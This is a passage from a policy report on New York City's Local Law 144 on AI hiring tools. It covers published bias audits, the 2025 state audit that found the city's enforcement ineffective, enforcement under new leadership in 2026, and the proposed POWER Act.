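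Employers may have overestimated the danger of publishing their audits. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024), Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, said he had not seen a published audit that was useful for a claim. The audits cover scores on particular tests and do not show who was hired or rejected. JetBlue had posted an audit of HireVue tools in which some groups received favourable scores less than 80% as often as others, but the figures combined several employers' applicants. But Klein could judge only the audits that employers released, and the ones they withheld may be more damaging.

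### What 116 published audits disclosed

The most complete count began as a public tracker. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York Civil Liberties Union built it because the audits were hard to find, according to the ACLU of Florida. In 2024, the Columbia News Service reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which later removed them.

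Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), extended this work to early November 2024. They found 44 audit reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job position separately. Six people spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports. They searched careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and often used one report to find others by the same auditor.

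Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap is weak evidence of noncompliance, because a system that only stores applications is not an AEDT and some of these companies may not hire in New York City.

Without a central register, employers chose where and in what format to post their audits. Some posted PDFs laid out as reports or slides, while others put the results directly on a web page. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same address, which erased the earlier figures for anyone who had not saved a copy. The researchers began making permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they saved it, so they dropped it from their data. DCWP's rules allow employers to overwrite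 old audits, since they require no archive.

Gerchick and colleagues also found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using their tools, in which case they did not need a new annual audit.

The researchers could not identify the date of first use for 86% of the audits, although employers must publish this "distribution date". Some employers may have put it on a separate page, as NBCUniversal did in its 2025 notice. The researchers also could not identify the job for 62% of the audits. The law does not require employers to disclose the job, so an applicant could read a full table of ratios without knowing whether it covered the kind of job they were applying for.

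Some reports pooled data from several employers, which made them even harder to interpret. Pfizer posted DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which used data on people across the country who applied to several employers in 2021 and 2022. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably all posted results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. DCWP allows this, but readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

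The biggest gap was in the demographic data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these people far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave them out of the ratios, which can hide a large disparity. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how large by assuming that everyone whose group was unknown belonged to a single group. That group's true selection rate must then lie within these limits:

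selected / (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women and half of the men, so the women's reported impact ratio is 0.8. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate falls to 40/120 and their ratio to 0.67. If it selected them all, the rate rises to 60/120 and the ratio to 1. With this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as the researchers acknowledge. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

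Even as published, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, which can each contain dozens of ratios, whereas the earlier study's nine low results out of 386 were individual ratios. Many employers or vendors were therefore willing to publish an unfavourable number. However, some auditors presented results in ways that could mislead applicants. One declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, although Local Law 144 has no pass mark.

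Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Employers would post each audit at a standard address on their own sites and keep earlier audits online. The audits would be machine-readable and accessible to people with disabilities, and would identify the tool, its version, the date of first use and the period the data covers. Auditors would also have to calculate how missing demographic data could change the results.

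These changes would spare job seekers most of the searching and make it much harder to replace or remove a result unnoticed. Groves and colleagues also call for a central repository. But a repository would not end null compliance, because an employer that considers its tool outside the law would have nothing to submit. To address that problem, Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the output.

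## The state audit of 2025 and the city's enforcement in 2026

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 mainly by waiting for complaints. A candidate or employee who suspects a violation can complain online or by calling 311, the city's line for information and services. DCWP asks for the name of the tool and details of any notice the person received. It can then investigate and seek a penalty.

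This approach works best against employers that have tried to comply. Candidates can report a notice that leaves out the job qualifications or links to an audit from two years ago, but those who received no notice usually have no reason to think that software scored their application. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about hiring algorithms, told the Columbia News Service that job seekers are "none the wiser", because all they see is a rejection, silence or an invitation to the next round. Missed notices, the violation that candidates are least able to detect, carry the law's heaviest potential penalties.

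### Two complaints in two years

In September 2024, more than 14 months after enforcement began, a DCWP spokesperson told the Columbia News Service that the city had received no complaints about the law. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the agency's commissioner, told the City Council that it had not received "a significant number" of complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports two complaints from July 2023 to June 2025.

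RiskTemplate sells compliance templates, and its guide makes at least one legal error, stating that employers must grant requests for an alternative selection process. But its count of complaints is consistent with both official statements. If the count and both statements are right, both complaints arrived after September 2024.

*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) followed the remark about complaints with a promise to "maintain a culture of compliance" through an "education-first approach". A low count could mean that employers were mostly obeying the law, but it is informative only if people can recognise a violation and get a complaint to the right office. A state audit later in 2025 found that many people could not get their complaints to the right office.

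### The Comptroller's audit

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, the state's elected chief auditor, released the audit in the first week of December 2025. It covered DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found the enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) and its Commission on Human Rights. They also read DCWP's policies, examined call-centre data, tried out the complaint process and rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account also includes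 DCWP's side.

The auditors made 12 test calls to 311 about automated hiring tools. By RiskTemplate's count, only three reached DCWP. Operators sent eight callers to the State Department of Labor, which does not enforce the city's law, and told one to complain to the employer. This matches the 75% failure rate that DLA Piper reports. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, according to Timko and Schmidt, and the online instructions did not explain how to file such a complaint.

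Misrouted calls are probably only a small part of the reason DCWP received so few complaints. If real callers had the same success rate as the auditors, the two complaints it received would represent about eight attempts. Even if only one caller in 20 had got through, that would mean about 40 attempts in two years, which is very few for a city of New York's size. Fixing the telephone line would help people who already know they have grounds to complain, but most applicants who never received a notice would still not call.

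### Thirty-two companies, one problem or seventeen

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union identified as posting bias audits, and it found one instance of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt sort these problems into audit quality, the auditor's independence, data and methodology, and public posting. They do not give a number for each category, so it is unclear how many of the 17 concerned the public audit summary. Their list does not include candidate notices. It is also unclear how many companies had problems, because one poor audit could produce several. As many as 17 of the 32 companies were affected if each problem was at a different company, but the number was much smaller if a few companies accounted for most of them.

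Still, a gap between one and 17 is too large to put down to differences of judgement alone. The auditors' explanation, according to DLA Piper, was that DCWP assessed the companies without using the Enforcement Workbook, its formal procedure for these reviews, or asking OTI for the technical help available to it. Mayuga had told the Council six months earlier that DCWP was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues", which makes the decision not to consult OTI hard to defend.

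DCWP also did not routinely track audit dates or check whether employers renewed their audits each year. This would have been one of the easier jobs, since a staff member with a list of web addresses could have spotted the old audits and asked those employers whether they still used the tool.

All 32 companies had published something, so the review provides little evidence about null compliance. According to a summary of the audit in DiNapoli's newsletter, reproduced on the blog 100 Percent Bronx as *Office of the New York State Comptroller* (2025), DCWP had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

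The Comptroller's staff tried to get around this by searching recent Equal Employment Opportunity Commission cases and Federal Trade Commission complaints for companies that sold or used hiring tools. That search can produce leads, but only about companies already named in a federal case or complaint. An investigator still needs the employer's records, or its staff's account of how they hire, to learn how recruiters used a score or whether the employer emailed its notices on time.

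### What DCWP accepted and what it refused

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP agreed to adopt ten in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to:

- explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool, train staff across its divisions and track each complaint from intake to enforcement;
- consult OTI and review bias audits more thoroughly;
- monitor whether employers meet the annual audit requirement;
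- use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documentation in its investigations.

It would not research why it received so few complaints or set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it said it might look at some of them. That answer is probably the partial acceptance.

DCWP said it would continue to rely mainly on complaints because it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and lacked resources. The first reason is weak, because DCWP had received almost no complaints, had missed most of the problems that the state's auditors saw in the same documents, and was now rejecting the recommendations most likely to produce evidence either way. Nobody has shown that noncompliance is widespread, but because DCWP does not look for violations, their absence from its files does not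 show that employers are obeying the law.

The argument about resources is stronger. Mayuga testified that the de Blasio administration gave DCWP no new resources for a law that covered businesses across the city and relied on a "novel" and undefined kind of audit. In the commissioner's view, the subject is still outside the agency's scope. A small agency might reasonably decide that its investigators could help more people by recovering unpaid wages. But some of the work DCWP did not do would have cost little. Checking the date on an audit and giving 311 operators correct instructions did not require AI specialists.

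The two sides also disagreed about outreach. Mayuga described roundtables with auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates, and messages to community boards, faith-based organisations and other city agencies. The Comptroller's auditors found that DCWP had done very little to educate people about the law. Both accounts could be accurate, since most of the outreach Mayuga described was aimed at organisations, and an individual applicant could easily have missed it.

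### Enforcement under Sam Levine

A month after the audit came out, Zohran Mamdani became mayor and Sam Levine took over DCWP. Levine had run the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he built a reputation for aggressive enforcement. By November 2026, the city had given DCWP a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). These additions considerably weaken the argument about resources.

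The agency's first priorities were outside Local Law 144. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* reports that Mamdani's executive orders in January directed the agency to pursue deceptive subscriptions and hidden charges, and that Levine promised to use "every tool at our disposal" against them. The new division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, and its head, Sam Krinsky, told Law360 in *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* that it would use data analysis to strengthen wage enforcement.

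The DoorDash recovery shows that DCWP can now pursue a large company in a case involving complicated records. But in that case, the agency knew which company to investigate and which workers it had to help. Under Local Law 144, it often first has to find out who is using a covered tool.

WilmerHale notes that DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas and that the agency may also open an inquiry with a request for information. If DCWP used these powers on employers that had posted nothing, it could ask what software they use and how recruiters treat its scores. An employer could no longer avoid those questions by deciding privately that its tool was outside the law. This would do more to address null compliance than any improvement to the complaint line, but DCWP would have to drop its 2025 position that it should not look for unreported violations.

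There are signs of interest in the subject. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early areas of focus and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools. The New York City Policy Forum's *Governing AI for Workers and Consumers* (2026) announced a keynote by Levine at the CUNY School of Law on 30 September, at an event about how the city could use "existing tools", of which Local Law 144 is one, as well as new safeguards to protect people from harmful uses of AI. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city was moving from warnings about AI to a more concrete strategy for regulating its effects on workers and consumers.

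As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of DCWP fining an employer or reaching a settlement with one under Local Law 144. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions during the audit period as "rare", which suggests there were some, but they name no employers or penalties. They add that DCWP did not follow up to make sure companies had fixed the problems. The agency may have sent warnings or settled matters privately, but other employers would have learned nothing from that. A law with modest fines for a first violation depends on employers believing that someone will eventually impose them.

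Other parts of city government have taken up the subject without changing the law's duties. Public Advocate Jumaane Williams, the elected watchdog over city agencies, published a report on AI regulation on 15 September. The report, *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), calls Local Law 144 the first law of its kind in the nation and treats it as an example of cities having to act without broad federal legislation. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. Its sponsors include Jennifer Gutiérrez, who criticized DCWP's 2023 rules. The study could supply some of the evidence DCWP said it lacked, but it would not give job candidates any new information when they apply.

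### The POWER Act

A bill before the Council could reduce the law's dependence on DCWP. Mamdani and Levine announced the People and Organizations Winning Economic Relief (POWER) Act on 6 October 2026, and Council Member Harvey Epstein introduced it two days later as Int. No. 1105. It would let workers, consumers, small businesses and nonprofits sue companies themselves "rather than relying on government agencies alone" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue*, 2026).

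According to lawyers at Ballard Spahr in Legal 500's *New York City's Proposed POWER Act* (2026), the bill would prohibit unfair, deceptive, abusive or "unlawful" practices in or affecting business, trade or commerce. Injured people could sue for themselves, others in the same situation or the general public, and nonprofits could bring certain claims for their members or the public. A successful plaintiff could recover actual damages, $2,500 per violation with no overall cap, and legal fees. The bill exempts only independently owned businesses that are not dominant in their field, have no more than four employees and earned less than $5 million in the previous year, so few employers that need software to sort applicants would be exempt.

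The city's main examples involve landlords, lenders to taxi drivers and for-profit schools. Whether the bill would also cover a missed notice under Local Law 144 depends largely on the word "unlawful", which the bill does not define. The argument for coverage is that an employer that screens candidates without the required notice has broken a city law in the course of business. Ballard Spahr's lawyers do not discuss hiring tools, but they think "unlawful" could extend the bill beyond the usual subjects of consumer protection. An employer could respond that the Council gave Local Law 144 its own penalties and enforcer, and that a general bill should not be read to replace them.

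Proving injury would be another obstacle. A candidate with a disability might show that a notice would have led them to ask for an accommodation, and that the tool rejected them without one. Most other candidates would have a harder time, because the employer could have refused their request for an alternative process anyway. A plaintiff might persuade a court that being screened without warning is itself an injury.

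If the bill does apply, it would change the incentives a good deal. At $2,500 for each violation, a thousand applicants who each missed one notice could claim $2.5 million, compared with $375,000 at DCWP's rate for first violations. Nonprofits could matter even more than individual applicants, because the civil liberties groups that tracked published audits already know where to look and would not need to wait for a rejected candidate to work out what had happened. They would still need some evidence that an employer used a covered tool before they could sue, but once a case was under way, they could demand internal records that the public cannot see today.

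Private suits would also make enforcement less sensitive to elections. Lorelei Salas, a former DCWP commissioner who supports the bill, told The Chief that it would keep protections from depending on "who is in power" (*Ripped-off workers and tenants would get new rights under Mamdani-backed Council bill*). A later mayor could reverse the change from Mayuga's education-first approach to Levine's more aggressive one as quickly as it was made. Business groups object that the bill would expose companies to a flood of litigation. That risk is real because the bill neither caps damages nor defines its central term, and some employers might stop using covered tools or claim that theirs are not covered.

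A separate proposal, the Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention Act, would let DCWP act faster against unconscionable practices, but its tests concern what consumers know and pay, so it would do little for job applicants. The POWER Act was still pending on 17 November, according to WilmerHale. *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits*, a Law360 article by Skadden lawyers, described the bill's enactment as uncertain.
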